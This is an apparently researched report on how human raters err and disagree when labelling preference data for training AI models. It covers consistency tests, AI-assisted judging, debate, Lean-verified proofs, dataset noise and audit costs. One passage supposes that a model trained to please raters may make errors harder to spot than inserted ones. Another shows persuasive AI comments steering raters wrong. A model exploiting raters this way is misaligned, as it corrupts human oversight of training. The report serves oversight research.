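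In two public datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, people scored the same or very similar items more than once. A pair of scores from one person was counted as inconsistent if the two differed by at least 15 points on a scale of about 100. By that measure, 20% of the pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms were inconsistent. One person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions to the same exchange, in which a user says hello and the model greets the user back. Another gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the same request worded differently.

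Ghafouri and colleagues then sorted 44 inconsistent scores of identical PRISM exchanges by cause. They attributed 25 to having no real opinion (a "non-attitude"), 14 to opinions formed on the spot, four to confusion about the task and one to a real but unfinished opinion. The non-attitudes make up 57% of the inconsistent cases, not of all labels. The researchers also found that inconsistency on generic material always reflected non-attitudes, but this is partly true by definition, because they define a non-attitude partly as a response to material that gives no basis for a preference, such as a greeting.

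In PluriHarms, raters who were less consistent than the median also rated prompts 13.2 points less harmful, on average, than more consistent raters did. Filtering out highly inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. If the inconsistent raters had shared the others' opinions and only added noise, removing them should have made the averages steadier without shifting them in one direction.

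The new verdicts aren't necessarily better. Part of the link between consistency and strictness may come from the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything between 90 and 100 has little room to be inconsistent by 15 points. A filter for consistency would then favour people who find most things harmful, including any who rate without much thought. Some verdicts would also flip if researchers removed the same number of raters at random, especially where opinion was nearly even. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering leads to better reward models.

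They also point out that a consistency check can't detect when raters interpret the same word differently. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will rate consistently, and so will someone who always takes it to mean "comforting". Rater C, who gave nearly every answer a 2 for boundaries, might have passed such a check easily.

### Telling error from disagreement

A developer can start by giving raters some of the same pairs again, without marking them as repeats, after enough time that the raters have forgotten their first choices. If two raters have the same preferences and differ only through occasional slips, each should agree with the other about as often as with their own earlier labels, even if slips are more common on close pairs. If raters agree with themselves clearly more often than with each other, some of their differences are stable.

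Suppose two raters each accidentally choose the response they like less on a random 10% of pairs. Each will then repeat their own label 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). If they agree with each other only 72.6% of the time, as OpenAI's screened contractors did, they must hold opposite preferences on about 15% of pairs. But if each also repeated their own labels only 72.6% of the time, accidental choices could account for all of the disagreement. OpenAI's figure is consistent with both cases, and most of its training comparisons had only one label.

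Stable differences between raters can still be errors, because two raters may have read the rubric differently or one may not know a fact that the other does. A developer can ask each of them what the criterion means and what in the output decided their choice, then supply the missing fact or clarify the wording and have them label similar pairs. OpenAI did something like this during the InstructGPT project. It stopped asking raters whether an output was "potentially harmful", because that required too much guessing about how people would use it, and asked narrower questions instead, such as whether the output contained violent content or denigrated a protected group.

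If raters understand the criterion in the same way, know the same facts and each give the same labels on another day, but still disagree with each other, they probably value different things. Discussion might still lead them to agree, but a developer should check their private labels on new pairs some days later, since people sometimes concede in a meeting without changing their minds.

The effect of training depends on why raters disagree. If they disagree because of slips or misreadings, training can reduce those errors and make the labels more accurate. If raters have no settled preference, training gives them a rule, much as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught people a rule for comparing routes on a map. The labels become consistent, but they reflect the views of whoever wrote the rule and can't be evidence of what the raters wanted. If raters have real preferences that conflict, training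 them to a target score makes some of them record a preference they don't hold. That is acceptable when raters are meant to apply the designers' judgment, but when they are supposed to represent the public, it destroys the information the developer hired them to provide.

Agreement rises in all of these cases, but the size of the rise can help show why. In the example with opposite preferences on 15% of pairs, training that removed every slip and changed nothing else would raise agreement to about 85%. If it rose to 95%, some raters must have changed their choices on contested pairs, either because they had misread the rubric or because they had put their own preferences aside. To find out which, a developer could have raters label a sample of pairs twice, once for the output the rubric favours and once for the output they would choose themselves. If Rater C gave an answer a 4 by the rubric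 and a 2 by their own judgment, the developer would have a usable label and would still know that a psychiatrist objected to the standard.

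## Studies of judging work beyond the rater's own ability

Raters can agree on what makes an answer good and still be unable to tell whether a particular answer meets that standard. Three people may all want an accurate translation of a contract, but if none of them reads the original language, they can't tell which translation is accurate. How much training can help raters depends on whether they could have produced the work themselves, could only check it, or could do neither.

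### Producing, checking or neither

Most research on rater training studies people judging work they could usually do themselves. An English teacher who scores a tenth-grader's essay could have written a better one, and a manager who appraises an analyst has often done the analyst's job. Experts have seen essays at every level and could write most of them, so they can choose anchor responses that range from the worst essays to the best.

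Some model outputs are also within the rater's own ability. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), AI agents worked on the central questions of two strong papers that had not yet been published. The papers' authors, who had already done the research themselves, graded the results.

In other cases the rater couldn't have produced the work but can check it. In November 2026 three computer scientists, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song, posted a faster method for finding the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. Aaronson (2026) writes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the problem had been open for decades. The three wrote that the main ideas came entirely from an AI model and that they then verified and simplified the argument.

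In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose between two translations into Lojban, an invented language. In one pair, the sentences differed by a single word, "klaku" or "krixa". A person who knows no Lojban and has no dictionary can judge only how convincing the model's explanation sounds.

The same person might be able to check the translation with a dictionary and twenty minutes. Time and tools can therefore matter as much as skill. Wen and colleagues' readers, for example, had the skill to check the passage but not enough time.

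### Accuracy with and without help

Recent experiments have measured how well people judge difficult material and how much AI help improves their judgment. Recchia and colleagues used two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind had people fact-check single sentences from a chatbot's answers. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues had people judge claims about little-known technologies after reading a debate between two copies of a model.

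| Experiment | Help | Accuracy without help | Accuracy with help | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recchia and colleagues, first study | Conversation with a model | 55% | 71% | 75% |
| Recchia and colleagues, second study | A model's answer, in addition to web research | 73% | 74% | 75% |
| Jain and colleagues, sentences the AI was unsure about | Search results and quotations | 71% | about 85% | 61% |
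| Carro and colleagues | Debate between two models | 41% | 58% | – |
| Carro and colleagues | One model arguing for an assigned side | 51% | 49% | – |

In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people answered four questions each, then talked to the model and answered again. They knew the model was usually but not always right. Talking to it raised their accuracy by 16 points, but they would have done better by copying its answer every time.

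Half of the participants also read arguments that the model had written for both answers. They deferred to the model less and were more accurate when it was wrong, but their overall accuracy was not significantly better. Promising a bonus made no clear difference.

Some participants caught the model's mistakes. In 72 conversations, the participant chose the right answer even though the model had got the question wrong beforehand. In 20 of these, the model gave the right answer this time. In 40 others, participants got the model to contradict itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. Looking for contradictions will work less well on a model that is consistently wrong.

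Bowman and colleagues had found more encouraging results in an earlier experiment, in 2022, where people talking to a model outperformed both the model and unaided people. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, participants did worse if they went beyond a single exchange. The researchers suspect that people answered when they already knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. This strategy helps only as long as people know things that the model doesn't.

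### More time and more expertise

The second study by Recchia and colleagues gave people more time. They paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of web research per question. Everyone saw the model's answer, and half also received a list of questions the model had written to guide their research. The list didn't help, perhaps because experts thought only about 40% of its questions were likely to be useful.

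A separate group of ten people did the research without AI help and got 73% right, about the same as the others. Their scores ranged from 50% to 90%, and the best two beat all 106 people who had seen the model's answers. In the first study, people with neither AI help nor sources got 55% right. The two studies had different participants, so the comparison is rough, but time and a search engine may have helped about as much as the model did.

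Participants who reported experience in medicine, law or invented languages were not significantly more accurate. In school scoring, where a rubric supplies much of the knowledge, raters' background also made little difference. But a yes-or-no question about experience is a crude measure of expertise and can't show how well a practising surgeon would have judged the surgical questions.

### Confidence without accuracy

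The freelancers were more confident in the model's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident whenever they found support for any part of the answer. For example, someone who confirms that the model defined a legal term correctly may trust its conclusion more, even though the model applied the term incorrectly.

*The explanation makes sense* (2026) found a similar effect when people classified news articles. Without help, they matched the reference labels 47% of the time. AI help raised their average confidence from 5.29 to 5.75, and confidence rose whether or not the AI's label matched the reference. Participants moved closer to the reference labels when the AI's label was right and its reasoning was clear, but they seemed to respond more to how persuasive the explanation was than to whether it was right.

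*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) gives an example in which AI help led raters to the wrong preference label. A user had asked whether music can have bad effects on hormones, and two replies made the same four points. The user preferred reply A, as did three unaided raters, each with 50% confidence. Three other raters saw an AI's comments, which praised reply B's "more complete and nuanced introduction". All three chose B, one with 100% confidence. The case shows that a plausible reason can decide a close comparison, but the researchers picked it because the help had failed, so it doesn't show how often that happens.

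### Evidence instead of a verdict

Jain and colleagues found a kind of help that worked better, an AI fact-checker that searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence, and its confidence was the share of runs that reached the most common verdict. On 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers, it was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for a majority vote among them.

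The AI was less accurate than people on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Also showing them the search results and quotations raised it to 91.3%, which implies they judged about 85% of the 280 sentences correctly. When people also saw the AI's explanation, verdict and confidence, they relied on the AI too much.

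A quotation helps because it turns a question the rater can't answer into one the rater can check. Few people know what year a minor treaty took effect, but most can see whether a quoted passage gives the same year as the chatbot.

As raters improved with practice, the quotations stopped helping, and the forms of help that pushed raters towards a verdict became harmful. A developer who tests a tool on new raters therefore needs to test it again once those raters have experience.

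Jain and colleagues also cite a study in which CriticGPT, a model trained to criticize other models' outputs, outperformed individual people. People working with CriticGPT did no better than CriticGPT alone.

### Debates between models

In a debate, the rater sees the best case for and against each answer. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 wrote three short arguments for a true claim, and another copy wrote three for a false one. About half of the human judges began with a mistaken belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic airliners had never existed. Across five experiments, 507 people each judged one debate.

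Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single model arguing for an assigned side did not help. The groups' different starting points weaken this comparison, since the debate group started ten points below the single-model group and finished only nine points above it. Random guessing would give 50%, so about half of the debate group's improvement could have come from misinformed people doubting their first answer. The best result, 65.3%, came from a weighted vote among several judges.

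Reading a debate didn't clearly teach people about its topic. When Carro and colleagues asked about a related claim afterwards, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the increase was not statistically significant. A rater who has just judged one debate well may therefore need another debate for the next question.

People may not be the best judges of debates. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people who read debates about COVID-19 claims judged 70.1% of the claims correctly, while AI judges that imitated people with various backgrounds and beliefs judged 78.5% correctly.

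These percentages are unlikely to hold for stronger models. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that larger models' outputs are harder to criticize, and that debate and similar methods succeed less often as the model under review gets stronger.

### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, developers can sometimes avoid the rater's limits by having a computer check the work. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic version of the P ≠ NP problem, and OpenAI released its own proof hours later. The result concerns two numbers calculated from a square table. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Larger tables have many more products, but the two numbers still differ only in that the determinant gives half of the products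 a minus sign.

Computers can calculate the determinant quickly even for large tables. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a blog post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, explains that Anthropic's proof rules out a similarly fast method for the permanent. Any method that uses only additions and multiplications needs at least about 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) steps for an n × n table, where c is a constant, and this number eventually exceeds any fixed power of n.

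Both companies also supplied their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check whether every step follows from the ones before it. 张 (2026) reports in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, a Chinese news report, that Anthropic released its proof before any mathematician had checked all of it by hand. Aaronson considers Lean certification well beyond what journals normally demand. Lean's check doesn't depend on confident prose or impressive vocabulary, which might influence a rater.

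Lean determines whether the proof establishes the theorem written in the code, but a person still has to judge whether that is the intended theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. In that version, a^n + b^n never equals c^n for natural numbers when n is at least 3. This is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

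No one could prove that version, so people would soon notice the mistake. A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous, because its proof will pass. Incomplete code can also mislead readers. OpenAI released 290 theorems with Lean code in October, and for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume that the code stated the main theorem.

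Five outside experts reviewed OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which is part of how physicists describe the forces between particles, is mathematically well defined. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) reports that the experts found the first formal theorem slightly too weak to show that OpenAI had constructed the theory. They wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed, and accepted the result.

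Douglas and colleagues said in an earlier statement that they were comparing the definitions in the code with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and the formal proof with the informal one. They later concluded that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work on which the proof rests. Lean can't detect missing credit, so finding it takes someone who knows the literature.

Checking a statement usually takes much less work than checking a proof, but can still be hard. The computer-checked classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the basic building blocks of symmetry, relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions. In mid-November, Xena knew of no one who claimed to have carefully checked all the important ones.

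Ordinary frame-of-reference training could help with the part of the work that still needs judgment. A trainer could give mathematicians a set of formal statements, some with known faults like the one in the Fermat example, ask them to decide whether each statement matches the intended theorem, and then explain the answers.

### Work with no such check

No program can check whether a research paper asks a useful question or a hospital reform plan is wise. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and its performance on open-ended tasks. They cite the study in which researchers graded AI agents' attempts at the researchers' own unpublished questions. The agents completed all the engineering without human help but made little progress on the questions, and the researchers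 rejected both papers.

Two papers are a small sample, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models. The test also depended on graders who had already done the research. If an agent answered a question that no person had answered, graders would have no results of their own to compare with its answer. They could check the code and the statistics, but might have to judge the central idea by how convincing it seemed. That would make the gap between verifiable and open-ended work harder to measure, since no one could reliably score the open-ended work.

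### Unreliable target scores and missing anchors

If target scores are often wrong, a qualification test can favour the worse rater. Suppose experts correctly pick the better output in 80% of a set of practice pairs. A rater who always recognizes the better output will match the experts on only 80% of the pairs, while a rater who has learned to make the same mistakes as the experts can match them on all of the pairs. With a pass mark of 90%, a long enough qualification test would reject the first rater and accept the second.

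The experiments on AI assistance avoid this problem only because someone knew the answers. Experts verified the answers that Recchia and colleagues used, and Jain and colleagues treated the labels of careful human raters as correct. If the AI fact-checker was right about a sentence and those raters were wrong, the study counted the AI as wrong. Experiments like these can show how non-experts judge work that experts understand, but not how experts would judge work that is beyond them too.

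Developers can get some reliable answers to check raters against without solving the hard problem themselves. They could insert an error into a proof or program known to be correct, then ask raters to find it. For other tasks, such as forecasts, they could wait for the outcome. Inserted errors would test only part of the skill, because a model trained to please raters may make mistakes that are harder to spot than those people think to insert.

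The top anchor response for an essay shows the best work that experts have found, so two outputs that are both better than it get the same top score, even if one is far better than the other. Choosing between the two outputs avoids this ceiling, but the rater still has to see which is better. Training made little difference to ratings of strong performances, even when experts could set the target scores.

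Outputs can also differ from the anchors in kind. Gasarch (2026) says in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* that most of the mathematics papers OpenAI released in October were hard to read, even for experts. Raters trained on human papers might mistake unclear writing for careless reasoning and mark down a correct proof. Gasarch's co-blogger Fortnow asked Claude to rewrite one of the proofs and got a clearer version, so the quality of the writing was little evidence of the quality of the mathematics. For such work, anchors would need to include badly written correct proofs and well-written wrong ones.

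### Checking parts and saying "I can't tell"

Raters who can't judge a whole output can still learn to check parts of it. Jain and colleagues asked people to label single sentences instead of whole answers because reliable labels were easier to collect that way. A rater who couldn't write the answer can often still check whether a cited source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether two passages contradict each other. A trainer can set target scores for these checks even when no one can set one for the whole output.

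Checking parts has limits. If a rater judges each of 20 claims correctly 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, the rater will judge all 20 correctly only about 36% of the time. An argument can also reach a false conclusion from true claims. Recchia and colleagues tried to guide people through the parts with a list of research questions, and it didn't help. But those people got no practice with feedback, the part of training that McCusker and Hauenstein found improved accuracy.

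Raters also need a way to say they can't tell. Jain and colleagues offered the option "Can't confidently assess", but asked raters to avoid it and counted it as wrong. This is reasonable for comparing people with an AI, but a poor way to encourage honest labels.

Suppose a rater is 95% accurate on 60 of 100 pairs and can only guess on the other 40. If the rater labels everything, they will get about 77 right and 23 wrong. If they decline the 40 hard pairs, they will get 57 right and 3 wrong. Counting each refusal as an error would give the rater 57% for declining the hard pairs and 77% for guessing.

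A developer could instead award one point for a correct label, give none for declining and deduct three for a wrong label. If the rater's chance of being right is p, answering earns p − 3(1 − p) points on average, which is above zero only when p is more than 75%. The developer can adjust the penalty to match the harm a wrong label would do. The scoring works only on pairs with a known winner, but if those pairs are unmarked, raters have a reason to apply the same threshold to every pair.

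The rule also requires raters to recognize when they are guessing, and the evidence on whether they can is mixed. Carro and colleagues found that judgments made with high confidence after a debate were more reliable, but the freelancers became more confident in wrong answers as they did more research. None of these experiments trained people to decline to judge. A trainer could include practice cases where the correct answer is "can't tell", such as a claim about a document the rater hasn't seen, and explain what information is missing.

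To test whether raters have learned to decline pairs they can't judge, a developer could include pairs with known answers and ask for a best guess whenever a rater declines one. If the guesses are right about half the time, as expected by chance, the raters were right to decline. If the guesses are as accurate as their other labels, the raters are too cautious. If the raters still make many mistakes on the pairs they choose to label, they haven't learned to recognize their limits.

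The developer must also decide how to handle the declined outputs. If it drops them, the reward model learns only from outputs that raters could judge, but during training it will still score outputs of the kind they couldn't. Experts or slower checks can settle some of these cases. For the rest, the developer could give an output a lower score when raters can't verify its main claims. That would penalize some correct answers but favour outputs that include evidence raters can check.

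## Data on errors in very large sets of labels

Schools collect so many scores that the volume of preference labels alone doesn't show a need for new methods. In the 2017 school tests that Palermo analysed, raters gave 644,670 scores to validity responses, which made up about 5% of their work. That implies roughly 13 million scores for short English answers in one spring.

Those scores came from only 432 questions, or about 30,000 scores per question. Most prompts in preference data appear only once, so they have no anchor responses or target score, and many pairs get a single label. A school score usually affects one student, whereas each preference label helps train a model that will score outputs no rater has seen.

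### What the published datasets contain

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes Community Alignment, a Meta dataset in which people in five countries repeatedly chose the best of four outputs. At least ten people judged the outputs for each of 2,582 prompts. After the first turn of a conversation, though, people wrote their own prompts, so two people who started with the same prompt soon judged different material.

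*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an NVIDIA dataset with three to five raters per pair. MultiPref, a smaller dataset, has four labels per pair, but *ResponseRank* (2025) trained on one randomly chosen label per pair to imitate typical RLHF data. Zhang and colleagues count one rater per prompt in PRISM and in HH, Anthropic's 2022 dataset. Meta's 2023 Llama 2 collection had more than a million comparisons.

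| Dataset | Comparisons | Raters | Raters per prompt or pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community Alignment | 233,319 | 3,603 | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 40,476 | Over 6,400 | 3 to 5 |
| MultiPref | 10,461 | 227 | 4 |
| PRISM | 27,172 | 1,500 | 1 |
| HH | 169,352 | 115 | 1 |

A developer can train a reward model on one label per comparison but can't use those labels to find out how often raters slip. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged pairs of answers twice, three days apart, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. If accidental choices explained all the changes, each label would have had a 20% chance of contradicting the rater's settled preference (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68), and a million such labels would contain about 200,000 slips. The real figure may be lower, because raters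 could also answer "about the same", and a move from a slight preference to that answer counted as a change.

Some benchmarks for reward models have the same weakness. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) lists several that rely on a majority vote and others that rely on one person's label. On a single-label benchmark, a reward model can lose points for a correct judgment if the rater made a mistake.

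Collecting several labels helps only if the developer keeps the disagreements. Wang and colleagues report an agreement of 0.89 for HelpSteer3-Preference, where 1 is perfect. They calculated it after keeping only the three most similar ratings for each pair and dropping any pair where those three differed by more than two points. Suppose five raters give −3, −2, 1, 2 and 2, where negative numbers favour the first output. The filter removes the two ratings that favour the first output, and the pair enters the dataset as a clear win for the second. The 0.89 is therefore the agreement after filtering, and two raters chosen at random would agree less.

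Even in the cleaned data, ratings differ between groups of raters. Raters from one company judged general, science and coding prompts, and their ratings cluster around a clear preference for one output or the other. Raters from another company judged prompts in other languages, and their ratings cluster near a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first company may have trained its raters to give stronger judgments, though the multilingual prompts may also have been easier. As with the A-level training teams, a developer who uses several suppliers should give them some of the same pairs.

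### Scoring programs that copy their raters' faults

Testing companies also train software on people's scores. Wind, Wolfe and colleagues (2018), in *The Influence of Rater Effects in Training Sets on the Psychometric Quality*, used ratings from a large writing test to study faults such as severity (scoring too low) and centrality (scoring too close to the middle). They found that essay-scoring programs trained on ratings with these faults may reproduce them, and noted that researchers have rarely examined the quality of the ratings used for training.

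If raters move every score halfway towards 3 on a five-point scale, an essay that deserves a 5 gets a 4, and a program that learns from their scores will also give it a 4. A program trained on severe ratings can affect every student, whereas a severe human rater affects only the students whose essays that rater scores.

Severity and centrality do less damage to preference labels, which record only the winner. A bias toward long answers can change the winner, and a reward model could learn that bias in the same way. The study by Wind and colleagues therefore gives developers good reason to check training labels for shared errors, but it can't show how large those errors are in preference data.

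### Adjusting for individual raters

A developer who collects scores can correct for strictness afterwards instead of retraining the raters. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, starts with a reward model and fits a line for each rater:

score = offset + slope × reward.

A generous rater has a high offset, and a rater who exaggerates differences has a steep slope. Because a line fitted to a handful of scores is unreliable, the method moves it towards the average line for all raters. The rater's own estimate gets a weight of

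w = τ²/(τ² + V),

where τ² is how much raters truly vary and V is the sampling variance of that rater's estimate. Suppose offsets have a standard deviation of 10 points on a 100-point scale, and individual scores scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 20. After four scores, V is 400/4 = 100 and w is 0.5, so the method treats a rater who seems 20 points too generous as 10 points too generous. After 16 scores, w is 0.8 and the correction is 16 points.

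Raj tested the method on real ratings. For 1,394 PRISM raters, it reduced the typical error in predicting their other scores from 25.5 points with one line for everyone to 23.3, a reduction of 8.58%. The reduction was 9.66% on the harm ratings in PluriHarms, and 7.55% when Raj fitted the lines to earlier PRISM scores and predicted later ones. But predictions became worse for 28.1% of PRISM raters. In a simulation, having to estimate τ² from the data added only about 0.2% to the error.

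The method doesn't work in every case. Raj also applied it to ratings of answers' coherence, grouping the ratings by prompt instead of by rater. The prediction error more than doubled for reward models built on two of the four language models tested.

These gains mostly don't carry over to preference labels. Correcting offsets alone reduced error on PRISM by 7.46%, but when one rater compares two outputs, the offset is the same for both and cancels out. A positive slope doesn't change which output is ahead either, and the reward model picked the winner 68.34% of the time with or without the correction. The correction can still matter in training, which uses the size of reward differences as well as their order. The average fit to held-out pairs improved by 5.7%, although a minority of raters accounted for the gain and the typical pair hardly changed.

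The method also can't remove a shared error, because it pulls each rater towards an average that contains the error. It pulls hardest on people with few ratings, and Raj warns that this could make the views of underrepresented groups look closer to the average than they are. Even so, a developer who collects scores may not need to spend much training time on strictness and could focus on mistakes that change which output wins.

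### Raters who change during the work

A correction fitted once assumes that the rater stays the same, but Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that distressing work could shift many raters' preferences together. In their calculation, if raters give 20% of the labels in an altered state, and that state makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the more emotionally validating answer, the overall chance that this answer is chosen rises by 3 points.

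For two evenly matched answers, that means a rise from 50% to 53%, which gives the validating answer about 0.12 more reward. Fully optimizing the language model with a KL penalty of strength λ then multiplies the odds that it gives that answer rather than the other by e^(0.12/λ). With λ at 0.1, the odds more than triple.

They also show why a large workforce may provide less information than it seems to. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and labels within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The shift would stay the same size, but the developer would be less able to measure it.

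All of these inputs are illustrative, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk tested no preference labels. Their planned pilot would check whether software can reliably measure features such as immediate emotional validation in the outputs of three versions of a public model. Even a clear result wouldn't show that the raters' state had caused those features. The repeated judgments in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* are real, but they show only that individuals changed their choices, not whether many people changed theirs in the same direction.

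A developer could test the idea by giving raters the same unmarked pairs before and after distressing batches of work. If the labels shifted in one direction, and only after those batches, changing the work schedule might help more than retraining the raters.

### The cost of an audit

Experts auditing 5% of a million labels would have to recheck 50,000 pairs. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), comparing two long responses took an average of 419 seconds, or about seven minutes. At that speed, the audit would take 5,833 hours, nearly three years of full-time work for one person. It would cost about $163,000 to $525,000 at the $28 to $90 an hour that Zhang and colleagues paid. Easier judgments would take much less time. Raters in *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) took just under a minute each, which would reduce the audit to about 800 hours.

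Estimating the overall error rate doesn't require an audit this large. If about 20% of the labels are wrong, a random sample of 1,500 would usually give an estimate within two percentage points of the true rate, and checking it would take 175 hours. But 50,000 checks could still be too few to judge individual raters. If the million labels came from as many people as worked on Community Alignment, each person would have given about 278 labels, and the experts would recheck only about 14 of each person's labels.

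Developers could save expert time by reusing pairs, as school programmes reuse validity responses. Experts could settle the correct answers for 1,000 pairs in about 117 hours, and the developer could show each pair to 50 raters without marking it as a check. This would produce 50,000 checks, but they would take raters' time, and the pairs may go out of date when the model changes. Hiring fewer raters for longer would allow more checks on each rater but make the group less representative of the public.

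### Ten labels on one prompt or one label on ten

With a fixed budget, a developer can ask many people about the same pair or one person about each of many pairs. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) compared 5,000 prompts with ten labels each to 50,000 prompts with one label each in *Judging with Confidence*. They trained language models to predict what share of people would prefer output B, then tested the models on 1,000 other prompts with ten labels each.

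Models trained on single labels matched the majority more often, by 87% to 83% for one base model and 86% to 83% for the other. One label can't show what share of people prefer an output, but the reward Li and colleagues used makes predicting the true share the best strategy over many similar prompts. They rewarded a prediction p with 1 − (p − y)², where y is 1 if the label favours B and 0 otherwise. If 70% of people prefer B, predicting 0.7 earns 0.79 on average, while predicting 1 earns 0.70.

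The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of spreading the labels out, because the single-label models were trained with reinforcement learning and the ten-label models were trained to imitate finished predictions. The training method clearly mattered, since one single-label model trained with a different reward formula on the same 50,000 labels had slightly larger prediction errors than its ten-label counterpart.

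All the training labels also came from a model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, which was given a randomly chosen persona each time. On 1,000 pairs that people had labelled, the single-label models matched the majority 73% of the time. The ten-label models did so about 70% of the time, or 72% if they were also trained on written reasoning.

The results of Li and colleagues give developers some reason to spend most of a training budget on new prompts, but developers still need some repeated labels to measure disagreement. A developer with a million labels could reserve 20,000 of them to have ten people judge each of 2,000 pairs.

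Neither design can reveal a preference for an answer that raters weren't shown. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people and found widely varying values in every country. Yet when models generated four answers in the ordinary way, only about 15% of the sets included one that reflected traditional values. A grieving user who wants a religious answer may see four secular ones, and the label records only the least unsuitable. Asking a model for four answers that "represent diverse values" raised the figure to 60%. More rater training wouldn't have solved this problem, because it came from the set of answers raters were given.

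### When models supply most of the labels

Models label much more cheaply than people do. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports that each human label cost about 8.3 cents and each GPT-5.2 label about a tenth of a cent. The task was to spot hate speech in short comments, so the difference may not be the same for preference labels.

The largest preference datasets therefore rely mainly on models. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) collected 40 million existing pairs and kept 26 million. People carefully checked a small set of pairs, which models used as examples when judging others. In the last and largest stage, models and reward models did all the checking.

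In an early version of the project, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve the reward model, but training on about 290,000 checked pairs produced a model that beat a much larger earlier one. When Liu and colleagues also trained on many of the discarded pairs with the winner reversed, the average score on seven benchmarks rose from 85.8 to 88.6, which suggests that many of the original labels were backwards.

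They also tested how people should check labels. The same people checked three similar sets of pairs with different amounts of help.

| What the people had | Gain in the reward model's average score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and two outputs | 0.4 points |
| Also a description of the task and guidelines for that pair | 1.1 points |
| Also search engines, AI assistants and rules for using them | 3.2 points |

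The three sets had already differed by up to 0.6 points before anyone checked them, so the first gain could be due to chance, but the last is much harder to explain that way. This is one of the few experiments to track how changes in raters' working methods affect the reward model, although it tested instructions and tools rather than training.

The guidelines also help with prompts that appear only once. Paying an expert to write a rubric for every pair would cost too much, but a model can write them. Liu and colleagues had models draft the guidelines, and people corrected them for the small set they checked. Elsewhere, people's work shifts towards writing general instructions for the models and checking a sample of the results.

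Mistakes in those instructions affect more labels than a rater's mistakes do. A rater who misread the instructions in the million-label example would spoil at most about 278 labels. If a rubric rewards citations without requiring that the sources exist, the model can apply that mistake to all one million. The labels would be very consistent, and people checking them with the same rubric would agree with the model.

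Automatic filters have a similar limit. *RightDiff* (2026) uses a model to write a rubric for each pair and choose a winner, then discards the output if the choice contradicts the dataset's label. If 10% of the labels are wrong and the model judges 85% of pairs correctly, with independent errors, only about 2% of the remaining pairs have a wrong label. But if the model makes the same mistake as the label on 80% of the mislabelled pairs, with the same overall accuracy, about 9% of the remaining pairs have a wrong label. The next model then also learns from rubrics that justify those wrong choices.

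Human checks on model labels are often small. For *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a set of 1,331 pairs of legal answers, people rechecked about 67 pairs (5%) without seeing the existing labels. They agreed with the automatic labels, and with each other, around 80% of the time, but with so few pairs the margin of error is about ten percentage points. Hiding the labels was sensible, since people in other experiments deferred to a model's answer when they saw it.

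A developer could also test the rubric by having some experts judge the sample without it. If those experts often prefer the output that the rubric ranks lower, the developer should review the rubric before collecting more labels.
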